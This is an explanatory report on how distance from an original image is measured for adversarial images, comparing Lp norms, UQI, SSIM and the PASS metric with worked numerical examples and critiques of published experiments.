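# PASS and Other Perceptual Metrics for Adversarial Images

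## What are adversarial images, and how is their distance from the original measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label such as "robin" or "stop sign" to a picture. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it but a person would still label it correctly. The unaltered picture is the original image, and the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two is the perturbation. Related tricks fooled spam filters in experiments as early as 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found a way to compute perturbations that fool neural networks, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

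The alterations can be tiny. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph that a well-known network labels "robin" with 98.23% confidence. After a change of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel, the network gives a wrong label, though the two photographs look alike. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) made a classifier mislabel everyday photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a difference of one brightness level that nobody could see.

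The definition of an adversarial image depends on what a person would see, so researchers need a way to measure how much the image was changed. Most use a pixel distance, which is calculated directly from the changes in pixel values. The alternatives are perceptual metrics, which are formulas or models meant to score how different two images look to a person. The Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score (PASS) is one of these metrics.

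### The standard condition

Write x for the original image, x′ for the adversarial image, y for the correct label and F for the classifier. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, set out the usual definition as three requirements that must hold together:

F(x) = y,  F(x′) ≠ y,  D(x, x′) ≤ ε

An altered image is adversarial if the classifier labels the original correctly but the altered image incorrectly, and the distance D between the two images is at most a budget, ε (epsilon). This condition uses D and ε in place of a viewer's judgment, on the assumption that a small enough distance leaves the true label unchanged.

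Not all papers use this definition. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some papers drop the first requirement and count any x′ whose label differs from that of x. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a much wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. This would include a spam picture composed from scratch to evade a filter, but such a picture has no original for D to compare it with.

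The choice of D and ε is part of the threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, what the attacker knows and which changes to the input are allowed. An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the classifier's internals, whereas a black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues argue that claims about a defence cannot be refuted by experiment unless its threat model is stated. They also argue that attackers should keep to that threat model. If a defence is claimed to be robust up to a distance of 1.5 under one measure, an attack that stays within 0.1 under a different measure may be informative, but it does not refute the claim. Replacing a pixel distance with a perceptual metric therefore changes what a robustness result means, even if the classifier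 and the test images stay the same.

Attacks use D in one of two ways. Let L be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct label. An attacker can fix the budget and do as much damage as possible within it, or insist on a wrong label and look for the nearest image that produces one:

maximise L(x′, y) subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε

minimise D(x, x′) subject to F(x′) ≠ y

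Fixed-budget attacks measure a classifier's accuracy under attack at a given budget, such as 50% at budget ε, while minimum-distance attacks measure how far, on average, an attacker has to change an image to fool the classifier.

### Pixel distances

The usual choices of D come from one family, the Lp norms. For images with n pixel values,

‖x − x′‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where i runs from 1 to n. Three members of the family dominate the literature:

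- L0 is the number of pixels that differ. It is a count, and the formula covers it only by convention.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²). It can stay small when many pixels change slightly.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|. It puts no limit on how many pixels change.

Comparing distances across papers requires checking the brightness scale, the counting rule and the picture size. Brightness runs from 0 to 255 in some papers and from 0 to 1 in others, which is why budgets often appear as fractions such as 8/255. A colour pixel holds three values. Carlini and Wagner count the pixel once under L0 if any of the three changes, while Sharif and colleagues count each changed value, so their L0 can reach 3,072 for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. L2 also grows with the size of the picture. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 of about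 1.7 at 32 by 32 pixels and about 12.2 at 224 by 224, although L-infinity is the same in both.

A patch of four grey pixels can show what these distances leave out. The original patch has values (100, 110, 120, 130), rising evenly from darker to lighter, and we compare it with two altered versions.

| Version | Pixel values | Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (110, 120, 130, 140) | (+10, +10, +10, +10) | 4 | 20 | 10 |
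| B | (110, 100, 110, 140) | (+10, −10, −10, +10) | 4 | 20 | 10 |

A is the same ramp, slightly brighter, and each pixel is still 10 levels above its left-hand neighbour. B dips, recovers and then jumps by 30, so it is no longer a ramp. Their distances from the original are still identical, because no Lp norm depends on the sign or position of each change. All sixteen ways of adding or subtracting 10 at the four pixels give the same distances. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, an engineering measure that Guo and colleagues list among the tests of imperceptibility, is also the same for A and B, at about 28.1 decibels, because it is only the mean squared change on a logarithmic scale.

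### How attacks spend the budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computes whether raising each pixel would raise or lower the classifier's loss, and then moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

With a budget of 10, FGSM turns the four-pixel patch into A if the gradient is positive at all four pixels, and into B if its signs are plus, minus, minus, plus. The classifier's weights determine which one it produces, regardless of how the result looks. Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why such a small step has such a large effect. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the changes add up to a shift of ε·m·n in the output. This shift grows with the number of pixels, while the L-infinity distance stays at ε.

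Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and brings the image back into the allowed set after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test. Under an L-infinity budget, bringing the image back means clipping each pixel. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives the rule that no value may be more than ε from its original or outside the range from 0 to 255. If the budget is 10 and a step moves a pixel from 100 to 113, clipping sets it to 110. A pixel that began at 250 can rise only to 255.

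These tools are still in regular use. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) describes PGD and a variant with momentum as the standard optimisers for L-infinity attacks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) applies L-infinity budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 to language models that take images as input. An attack on these models succeeds if it makes the caption or answer worse, rather than if it produces a wrong label.

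Researchers usually choose ε by eye. Kurakin and colleagues went no higher than 16 levels out of 255 because perturbations of that size look like slight noise to viewers, if they notice them at all. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts examined physical adversarial images and chose the imperceptible level for each attack by majority vote, settling on 16/255 for L-infinity and 2 for L2. People make this judgement once, when they choose ε, and the same value then applies to every image, whether it shows a clear sky or a gravel path.

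The researchers who developed the standard attacks did not treat these distances as models of human vision. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric perfectly measures how similar images look to people, and they left the search for a good one to others. Mądry and colleagues named fuller notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for research.

### What "looks the same" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that "look the same" can mean different things. In the strictest sense, two images look the same when a viewer comparing them cannot detect any difference. Many definitions use this sense. For example, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines adversarial perturbations as imperceptible changes and confines them to an Lp ball, the set of all images within a given Lp distance of the original. A weaker sense allows visible changes that don't arouse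 suspicion, such as slight grain that a viewer would attribute to a cheap camera. The loosest sense requires only that the object remain recognisable, as does the definition of an adversarial image at the head of this section.

The constraints on an adversarial image depend on the attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border, so the pirate needs to preserve only the content. Someone who wears a disguise to get past a face-recognition camera while guards stand by needs a face that passes for a real, uncovered one, but it need not resemble their own. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need a strictly undetectable change and found no compelling case. They add that, even for the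 same pair of images, detectability varies with how long the viewer looks and how much the viewer wants to find a difference.

Distance from the original suits the strictest of these senses, which involves comparing the two images. It suits suspicion less well, because an image can be far from its original and still look ordinary to the guard or the moderator, who has usually never seen the original and judges the altered image alone.

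### Two ways for a measure to fail

For a given definition of similarity, Sharif and colleagues describe two ways the condition D(x, x′) ≤ ε can fail. It is not necessary for similarity if some images that look like the original violate it, and it is not sufficient if some images that satisfy it don't look like the original.

An altered image can look like its original even when the Lp distance between them is large. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel flips every value from one extreme to the other, the largest distance possible, but the pattern looks much the same. Sharif and colleagues point to two small colour pictures, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly moved or turned until a network mislabelled them. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the altered pictures lay at an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from their originals, out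 of a possible 55.43, and at an L-infinity distance of at least 0.87 out of 1, both far beyond any usual budget. Sharif and colleagues also showed people images from within budgets that earlier papers had used, and found that a small Lp distance does not guarantee that an image looks like its original.

If the condition is not necessary, an attacker who respects it misses usable images, and a defender who prepares only for images within the budget remains exposed to the rest. This particularly affects adversarial training, which generates adversarial images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. If the condition is not sufficient, the defender trains the classifier to keep the original label on images that people would label differently.

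Adjusting ε reduces one failure but worsens the other. A larger ε admits more images that look like the original, but also more that don't. In the four-pixel patch, A and B are equally far from the original under all three norms, so no ε can admit the brightened ramp and exclude the broken one. Separating them requires a different distance function D.

### Asking people

Pixel distances and most of the perceptual metrics proposed for adversarial images are full-reference metrics, which compare an altered image with its original, whereas a no-reference metric scores a single image. To test whether a full-reference metric matches human perception, researchers must compare it with people's answers about the images, and what those answers can show depends on the form of the question.

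Similarity in the strict sense is measured with a detection test. The just noticeable difference is the smallest change that viewers detect in a fixed share of trials, which is set by convention. In one detection test, called ABX, a viewer sees images A and B, then a copy of one of them, X, and has to say which one it matches. Viewers who do no better than chance cannot tell A from B under those conditions.

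In rating tests, viewers instead score each image on a scale, often from 1 for bad to 5 for excellent, and the average over viewers is the image's mean opinion score. The method developed in television engineering, where ITU's *Methodology for the subjective assessment of the quality of television pictures* (2012), a standard from the United Nations telecommunications agency, recommends procedures in which viewers see both the reference and the impaired picture. One procedure uses a scale whose top two grades are "imperceptible" and "perceptible, but not annoying", so a single test can show both when a change becomes visible and when it starts to bother people. Researchers then check how closely a metric's scores follow the mean opinion scores across many images.

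In a choice test, the viewer sees a reference and two altered versions of it and picks the one that is closer. This is easier than grading, and it avoids the problem that two people may give the same image different grades. Researchers usually report a metric's agreement rate, the share of human choices it reproduces. Guessing gives 50%, and the maximum is below 100% when viewers disagree. If they split 80 to 20 over a pair, no metric can match more than 80% of their votes on it. With the four-pixel ramp as reference and A and B as the candidates, every Lp norm returns a tie. Viewers must pick the closer image even when neither looks like the reference, so a metric can agree well with their choices and still give no guidance on where to set ε.

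## What do the Universal Quality Index and SSIM compute?

The Universal Quality Index (UQI) and its successor, the structural similarity index (SSIM), measure how similar two images are by comparing them patch by patch. For each pair of patches, they compare the average brightness, the contrast, and whether the pixel values rise and fall together. Lp norms don't account for this last property, which is enough to distinguish the brightened ramp A from the broken ramp B. Identical images score 1 on both indices, so a limit on an attack is a minimum score instead of a maximum distance.

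### The formula and its three factors

Zhou Wang and Alan Bovik, then at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed UQI in *A Universal Image Quality Index* (2002). The index contains no model of the eye, but they found that it matched viewers' judgments surprisingly well, and much better than mean squared error did. For a patch of the original image and the same patch of the altered image, let μ and μ′ be the mean pixel values, σ² and σ′² the variances, and c the covariance. The covariance is the average product of the two patches' deviations from their own means. Then

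UQI = 4cμμ′ / [(σ² + σ′²)(μ² + μ′²)]

This is the product of three factors:

- brightness: 2μμ′ / (μ² + μ′²)
- contrast: 2σσ′ / (σ² + σ′²)
- correlation: c / (σσ′)

The first two factors share the form 2ab / (a² + b²), which depends only on the ratio of a to b. It equals 1 when they are equal and falls as their ratio moves away from 1. Adding 10 levels to a patch with a mean of 115 lowers the brightness factor only to 0.997, while adding 10 to a dark patch with a mean of 20 lowers it to 0.923. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) point out in *Image Quality Assessment* that this roughly agrees with Weber's law, by which the smallest visible change in brightness grows in proportion to the background brightness.

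The third factor is the ordinary correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the altered patch is a brightened or contrast-stretched copy of the original, and −1 if light and dark are swapped. UQI therefore runs from −1 to 1. UQI treats correlation separately because the light coming off a surface is the product of the illumination and the surface's reflectance. Dimming a lamp changes the brightness and contrast of a photograph, but not the shapes of the objects in it.

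In the four-pixel patch from the previous section, the original is (100, 110, 120, 130), A is (110, 120, 130, 140) and B is (110, 100, 110, 140). The variances and covariances here use a divisor of 3, one less than the number of pixels, but the divisor cancels out of UQI.

| | Original | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 115 | 125 | 115 |
| Deviations from the mean | −15, −5, 5, 15 | −15, −5, 5, 15 | −5, −15, −5, 25 |
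| Variance | 166.7 | 166.7 | 300 |
| Covariance with the original | – | 166.7 | 166.7 |
| Brightness factor | – | 0.997 | 1 |
| Contrast factor | – | 1 | 0.958 |
| Correlation factor | – | 1 | 0.745 |
| UQI | – | 0.997 | 0.714 |

A's brightness factor is slightly below 1, at 2 × 115 × 125 / (115² + 125²) = 28,750 / 28,850 = 0.997, and its other two factors are 1. B has the right mean but too much variance, and the extra variance is uncorrelated with the ramp. Its contrast factor is 2 × √(166.7 × 300) / (166.7 + 300) = 0.958, its correlation is 166.7 / √(166.7 × 300) = 0.745, and their product is 0.714.

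Across all sixteen ways of adding or subtracting 10 at each pixel, UQI ranges from 0.997 for A to 0.333 for (110, 120, 110, 120), which has lost the ramp's overall slope.

UQI makes this comparison within a window of 8 by 8 pixels that moves across the image one pixel at a time. The image's score is the average over all window positions, of which a 32 by 32 pixel image has 625. Wang and colleagues give several reasons for working locally. Brightness and contrast vary across an image, and the damage may too. At a normal distance, a viewer sees only a small area sharply at any moment. The window scores can also serve as a map of where the two images differ.

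### Flat areas

UQI breaks down where the picture has little or no texture, as in a clear sky or a painted wall. Take a flat patch, (100, 100, 100, 100), and alter each pixel by a single level to get (101, 99, 101, 99). Nobody would notice. The means are both 100, so the brightness factor is 1. But the flat patch never deviates from its mean, so the covariance is 0, and

UQI = (4 × 0 × 100 × 100) / [(0 + 1.33)(100² + 100²)] = 0

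The broken ramp, with changes ten times as large, scored 0.714. On a perfectly flat original, any ripple scores 0, whether its height is 1 level or 50.

If both patches are flat, their variances sum to 0 and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, even when the patches are identical. The same happens if both patches are completely black, because both means are then 0. A program that computes UQI needs an extra rule to assign these windows a value.

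Photographs contain many nearly flat windows, and the averaging gives each of them the same weight as a detailed window. UQI did well in its designers' first, simple tests but gave unsatisfactory results on a larger set of 344 compressed photographs. Wang and colleagues think the near-zero denominators in flat regions were the main cause.

### How SSIM repairs the formula

SSIM adds a small constant to each part of the fraction:

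SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁)(2c + C₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂)]

When both constants are 0, SSIM is the same as UQI. The usual values are C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5 and C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5, where 255 is the range of pixel values in an 8-bit image. Wang and colleagues call the multipliers 0.01 and 0.03 somewhat arbitrary, and report that varying them hardly changed their results.

On the flat patch with the one-level ripple, the brightness part is again 1, and the rest is

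(2 × 0 + 58.5) / (0 + 1.33 + 58.5) = 0.98

The constant makes little difference once the variances are much larger than 58.5. The table below compares the two formulas on several four-pixel pairs, including the shifted stripes from the previous section.

| Original | Altered | UQI | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 110, 120, 130) | A, the brightened ramp | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| (100, 110, 120, 130) | B, the broken ramp | 0.714 | 0.746 |
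| (100, 100, 100, 100) | (101, 99, 101, 99) | 0 | 0.978 |
| (100, 100, 100, 100) | (100, 100, 100, 100) | undefined | 1 |
| (100, 100, 100, 100) | (110, 110, 110, 110) | undefined | 0.995 |
| (0, 255, 0, 255) | (255, 0, 255, 0) | −1 | −0.997 |

The square window of UQI tends to leave blocky patterns in the map of local scores. For SSIM, Wang and colleagues replaced it with an 11 by 11 window whose weights follow a circular Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, so pixels near the centre count most and those at the edge count for almost nothing. The final score is again a plain average over all positions. Wang and colleagues call this average mean SSIM, but papers usually call it SSIM too.

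Unlike a pixel distance, SSIM depends on the original image as well as the perturbation. Suppose an attack changes every pixel by 8 levels, up as often as down, in a pattern unrelated to the picture. In a window of perfectly uniform sky, SSIM falls to 58.5 / (64 + 58.5), or about 0.48. In a window of gravel with a standard deviation of 40 levels, it is about 0.98. The L-infinity distance is 8 in both windows. People likewise find noise harder to see against a busy background, an effect called contrast masking.

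In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) repeated the comparison of A and B on a full photograph. They added 20 levels to every pixel of one copy, and randomly added or subtracted 20 levels at each pixel of another. Both copies had a mean squared error of 400, and every Lp norm of the change was the same for both. The two copies look drastically different, and SSIM was 0.982 for the brightened copy and 0.403 for the noisy one.

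Wang and colleagues had earlier searched for the highest and lowest SSIM at a fixed mean squared error. They started with a noisy photograph that had a mean squared error of 2,500 and an SSIM of 0.30, then followed the gradient of SSIM up and down. The image they reached at 0.93 keeps the local structure of the original very well, while the one at −0.54 changes it dramatically and in places turns light into dark. An attacker can use the same gradient to keep an adversarial image close to its original under SSIM.

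An SSIM score is hard to interpret without the settings used to compute it. The constants depend on the brightness scale, and for pixel values from 0 to 1 they are 0.0001 and 0.0009. If a program mistakenly uses the 8-bit constants for these values, the broken ramp scores above 0.9999. Image size also matters, because an 11 by 11 window covers about 12% of a 32 by 32 pixel image but only 0.24% of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

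Colour is a further source of differences. Wang and colleagues used only the luminance of each photograph (its brightness without its colour), and halved the resolution first. They found that including colour made little difference on their compressed photographs, but warned against assuming that this holds in general. If an attack changed an image's hues but not its luminance, the image would score a perfect 1 under their procedure.

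### Look-alikes with low scores

The constants do not fix the problem shown by the striped pattern in the table. SSIM compares each pixel with the pixel at the same position in the other image, so a small movement can destroy the correlation even if the picture looks the same. A minimum SSIM is therefore not a necessary condition for similarity, which is one of the two failures described earlier.

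Sharif and colleagues give the example of the slightly moved picture of a horse from the previous section. Its SSIM with the original is 0.36, so a minimum score above 0.36 would exclude it even though it looks like the original. A viewer who compared the two side by side could probably tell that one had moved, so the example counts against SSIM only if similarity allows for visible differences.

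Wang and Bovik, who helped design SSIM, found the same weakness when they scored altered versions of a portrait of Einstein. Slight sideways shifts gave an SSIM of about 0.40, small rotations gave 0.55, and zooming out a little gave 0.51, though they considered the loss of quality negligible. Versions with obvious noise or heavy compression scored higher, at 0.58. A variant called CW-SSIM, which compares wavelet coefficients (measures of local detail at several scales) instead of pixels, scored the shifted, rotated and zoomed portraits between 0.92 and 0.93, and the compressed one at 0.63. The Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score instead aligns the two images before computing SSIM.

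### Different subjects with high scores

Sharif and colleagues also show the opposite failure. They compared two photographs with altered versions that showed a different animal or person, and with copies that had uniform noise added.

| Photograph | SSIM with a different subject | SSIM with a noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Person | 0.95 | 0.87 |

For the second row, they swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig. Viewers would not name the same person in both images, so a high SSIM does not guarantee that two images are similar. Changing the minimum score does not solve the problem. A minimum low enough to accept the noisy animal, 0.77 or less, also accepts both substitutions. A minimum above 0.95 excludes the substitutions, but it also excludes both noisy copies.

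Averaging over windows probably explains this. If 90% of the windows in a picture are unchanged and the other 10% score only 0.5, the average is still 0.95. A face can identify the person in a photograph yet fill only a small part of it, while noise lowers the score in every window. Wang and colleagues mention that one could give some regions more weight than others, but the standard version of SSIM weights every window equally, regardless of its importance.

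These few pictures were hand-picked, so they show that the failures exist but not how often an attack would encounter them. Adding a second measure may not remove the failures. As Sharif and colleagues note, a rule that requires several conditions is not necessary for similarity if any one of those conditions is not necessary. For example, requiring both a high SSIM and a small L-infinity distance still excludes the horse. If the rule instead accepts an image that meets any one of several conditions, a single insufficient condition makes the rule insufficient.

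### UQI on adversarial images

In 2018, Sharif and colleagues listed UQI among the measures that nobody had yet tried on adversarial images and warned that it might fail in the same two ways. Researchers have since used it, mostly alongside many other scores.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AFLOW*, used UQI as one of eight scores to evaluate a new attack. The attack converts an image into a code with a normalising flow, a neural network that can run backwards without losing information, and adjusts the code until the resulting image fools the classifier. They report a UQI of 0.9844 for their attack, compared with 0.9653 to 0.9839 for seven standard gradient-based attacks, and conclude that their images are the closest to the originals.

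However, UQI barely separates these attacks. The runner-up among the seven, a variant of FGSM, trails by only 0.0005 on UQI but by much more on SSIM, where it scores 0.9186 against 0.9952. Liu and colleagues did not ask viewers to rate the images, so their results cannot show which measure is closer to what people see.

Their UQI figures also appear to contain an error. UQI cannot exceed 1, but three other attacks are listed with values of 11.9, 7.7 and 7.8. The L2 distances listed for the same attacks are 0.998, 0.997 and 0.983, so the two sets of numbers were probably swapped. If so, two of the three attacks have a higher UQI than the new one, and the claim that it scores best on this measure is wrong.

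Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether UQI and other measurements of a perturbation can predict if a detector, a program that screens images for signs of attack, will catch it. They ran ten attacks in 222 configurations on 100 small photographs, which produced 18,062 adversarial images that fooled the classifier. For each image, they computed four Lp norms and eight quality measures, including UQI. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether each of two detectors, MagNet and Feature Squeezing, would flag the image.

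| Measures given to the random forest | Accuracy for MagNet | Accuracy for Feature Squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| L1 alone | 0.836 | 0.832 |
| Best single quality measure (PSNR-B) | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| All four Lp norms | 0.912 | 0.915 |
| All eight quality measures | 0.936 | 0.949 |

The quality measures did somewhat better than the norms, but UQI contributed little to the improvement. It was not among the four best measures when each was used alone, nor in the best set of four for either detector. The two most informative measures for both detectors were mean squared error and PSNR-B, a version of peak signal-to-noise ratio that penalizes blocky patterns. Mean squared error is the square of L2 divided by the number of pixel values, so one of the two leading quality measures was itself a pixel distance.

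The high accuracy also depended on the random forest having seen the attack in training. Puccetti and colleagues trained it on nine attacks and tested it on the tenth, with all twelve measures available. Its predictions were perfect when the tenth attack was an iterative version of FGSM. When it was Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, accuracy fell to 0.404 for MagNet and 0.319 for Feature Squeezing, which is worse than random guessing.

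They still hoped that the measures could group similar attacks, so that a researcher could test a defence against one attack from each group. The same team tested this idea in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (2024), using twelve attacks, two classifiers and the same twelve measures, and the grouping mostly failed. Only one pair of attacks clearly belonged together on both classifiers. Both attacks search for the boundary of the correct label's region using only the classifier's answers. FGSM and its iterative version formed a weaker pair. The team concluded that leaving out attacks based on such measurements can undermine the test of a defence. In the six sample images for which they print every measurement, UQI stays between 0.96 and 1.00, while L2 ranges from 0.21 to 4.08.

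Recent work tends to leave UQI out. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues list four measures of imperceptibility, including SSIM but not UQI. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures for its attack images. The only one from the UQI and SSIM family is MS-SSIM, which computes SSIM at several resolutions.

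## How does PASS work, and what has it been shown to do?

SSIM gives low scores to images that have shifted only slightly, like the portrait and the horse in the previous section. To address this for adversarial images, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) proposed the Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score (PASS) in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*. PASS first aligns the altered image with the original, then computes SSIM on the aligned pair. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

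### Another view of the same thing

Most earlier papers assumed that adversarial perturbations were imperceptible and measured them with Lp norms. Rozsa and colleagues objected to both. Lp norms react strongly to small movements, as the shifted stripes showed, and strictly requiring changes to be imperceptible rules out many images that a classifier should get right.

Their example is a face-verification system with a human operator. If someone turns slightly, the picture changes noticeably, but the operator still sees another view of the same face. If the face's proportions are reversed or the picture is full of noise, the operator may still recognise the person but will notice that something is wrong with the data. PASS is meant to measure whether the altered image could plausibly be a different view of the same thing, as well as how similar the two images are pixel by pixel. This is close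 to the weaker sense of "looks the same" described earlier, which allows visible changes as long as they don't arouse suspicion.

### Alignment, then SSIM

The alignment uses a homography, a 3 by 3 matrix H that moves every pixel (u, v) of an image to (a/c, b/c), where (a, b, c) is H multiplied by (u, v, 1). A homography can shift, rotate or stretch an image, or tilt it like a flat poster photographed from an angle.

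Write ψ(x′, x) for the adversarial image x′ after H has moved it onto the original x. Rozsa and colleagues choose the H that minimises

‖ x̄/‖x̄‖ − ψ̄/‖ψ̄‖ ‖

The bar means that the image's average brightness has been subtracted, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. Both terms have length 1, so the square of this distance equals 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two images. Minimising the distance therefore maximises ρ, which is called the enhanced correlation coefficient (ECC) in this setting. Changes in overall brightness and contrast don't affect ρ, so a darkened copy is as easy to align as an exact one.

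The second step is SSIM with its usual settings:

PASS(x′, x) = SSIM(ψ(x′, x), x)

Suppose the original is a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels with a background of 200 and a vertical line, one pixel wide, with a value of 50. An attacker moves the line one pixel to the right. This changes 64 pixels by 150 levels each, so L-infinity is 150 and L2 is 1,200. SSIM falls to about 0.50, because the two lines no longer overlap in any window. The homography that undoes the move is

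H = [1 0 −1; 0 1 0; 0 0 1]

which subtracts 1 from every horizontal position. The lines now coincide. The shift leaves one empty column at the right-hand edge, and if the program fills it with the neighbouring background, PASS is exactly 1.

FGSM and PGD, by contrast, change pixel values without moving anything, so there is nothing to align. The best H is then close to the identity matrix, which leaves every pixel where it is, and PASS is practically the same as SSIM. All the attacks that Rozsa and colleagues scored with PASS are of this kind, so their experiments, described below, didn't really test the alignment step, which is the only thing PASS adds to SSIM.

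### A definition with a threshold

Rozsa and colleagues use PASS to turn the unstated requirement of imperceptibility into an explicit condition. An altered image x′ of an original with label y is adversarial if

F(x′) ≠ y and PASS(x′, x) ≥ τ

where τ (tau) is a threshold between 0 and 1. If several images qualify, they take the closest one, and they allow either 1 − PASS or an Lp norm as the distance. In the first case, the definition is the standard condition from the start of this report with D = 1 − PASS and ε = 1 − τ.

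Rozsa and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a photograph of a goldfish. FGSM and one of its variants both fooled the image classifier GoogLeNet into labelling the goldfish "starfish" and "loggerhead turtle", but the researchers counted both attempts as failures because their PASS scores were below the threshold. Two images from the researchers' own hot/cold attack, which GoogLeNet labelled "mud turtle" and "box turtle", scored high enough to count as successes.

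### The hot/cold attack

Rozsa and colleagues wanted more variety than FGSM, which produces one direction of change per original image. Their first alternative, the fast gradient value method, drops FGSM's sign function and changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, but it also produces only one direction per image. The hot/cold attack produces one direction for each wrong label.

The attack works on the layer just before the classifier's final probabilities. This layer holds one score per label. Suppose the scores for an image of a handwritten 9 are 12 for "9" and 5 for "4". To push the image towards "4", the attacker writes a new list of scores with +5 for "4" (the hot label), −12 for "9" (the cold label) and 0 for the other eight digits. Backpropagation, which carries gradients backwards through a network, converts this list into a direction of change for the pixels.

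The attacker then moves the image along that direction in growing steps until the classifier's label changes, and searches within the last step for the smallest change that flips the label. Going further in the same direction, for example by making the perturbation 5% larger, produces what Rozsa and colleagues call a hard positive. They wanted to train networks on these images, on the theory that a network learns more from images somewhat past the point where the label first changes.

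### Experiments on handwritten digits

Most of the experiments used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and LeNet, a small early neural network. FGSM images had a noticeably lower L-infinity distance than fast gradient value images, but also a significantly lower PASS. For one image of a 9, the fast gradient value image had a PASS of 0.979 and a largest pixel change of 22 levels, while hot/cold images aimed at the two most similar digits had PASS scores of 0.977 and 0.965.

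The black background of these images probably explains much of the difference. FGSM changes almost the whole picture, while the fast gradient value method concentrates its changes. Suppose FGSM has a budget of 20 and raises half the pixels in a black window, leaving the rest at 0 because they can't go any lower. The window then has a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, and its SSIM is about 0.02. A few windows like this sharply lower the image's average SSIM. L-infinity is 20 whether the changes cover the background or only the digit.

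PASS and L-infinity thus rank the two attacks in opposite order. Viewers might well think that grain all over the background looks worse than slightly uneven strokes, which would match the PASS ranking, but Rozsa and colleagues did not ask any viewers, so the experiment doesn't show which ranking is better.

They then tested the attacks as a source of training data. They trained three LeNets on the standard 60,000 MNIST images and fine-tuned each three times on various sets of altered images. The table shows the error on 10,000 ordinary test images and 70,000 altered ones kept out of training.

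| Extra training images | Error on ordinary images | Error on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.937% | 64.21% |
| FGSM | 0.790% | 31.06% |
| Fast gradient value | 0.697% | 29.61% |
| One million randomly distorted digits | 0.697% | 48.35% |
| Hot/cold, all nine wrong labels | 0.683% | 21.10% |
| Hot/cold, including perturbations 5% larger | 0.673% | 14.85% |

The best set cut errors on ordinary images from about 94 to 67 in 10,000. The last two rows differ by one error in 10,000 on ordinary images, well within the variation between runs, so the larger perturbations made a clear difference only on altered images.

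However, the test on altered images favours networks trained on hot/cold images. The 70,000 altered test images are split evenly among 14 types, 12 of which are versions of hot/cold, so these networks were tested mostly on the kind of attack they had already seen. The two hot/cold training sets in the table are also larger, with about 340,000 images each, compared with 37,663 in the fast gradient value set. Size alone can't explain the ranking, since training on the million random distortions gave the worst results on altered images.

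All of these error rates reflect the training data and don't depend on the images' PASS scores. Only one of the MNIST training experiments used the metric itself. In it, Rozsa and colleagues sorted the altered images by PASS and trained separate networks on different ranges. Training on images with intermediate scores worked best. Networks trained on the highest-scoring images made more mistakes on ordinary digits and many more on altered ones, while a network trained only on scores between 0.8 and 0.9 did well on altered images from every range.

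This result makes PASS a useful way to sort training images, but it is weak evidence that the score matches human vision. Along any one direction of attack, a larger perturbation generally lowers PASS and raises L2, so sorting by L2 might have picked out much the same images. The experiments did not include that comparison.

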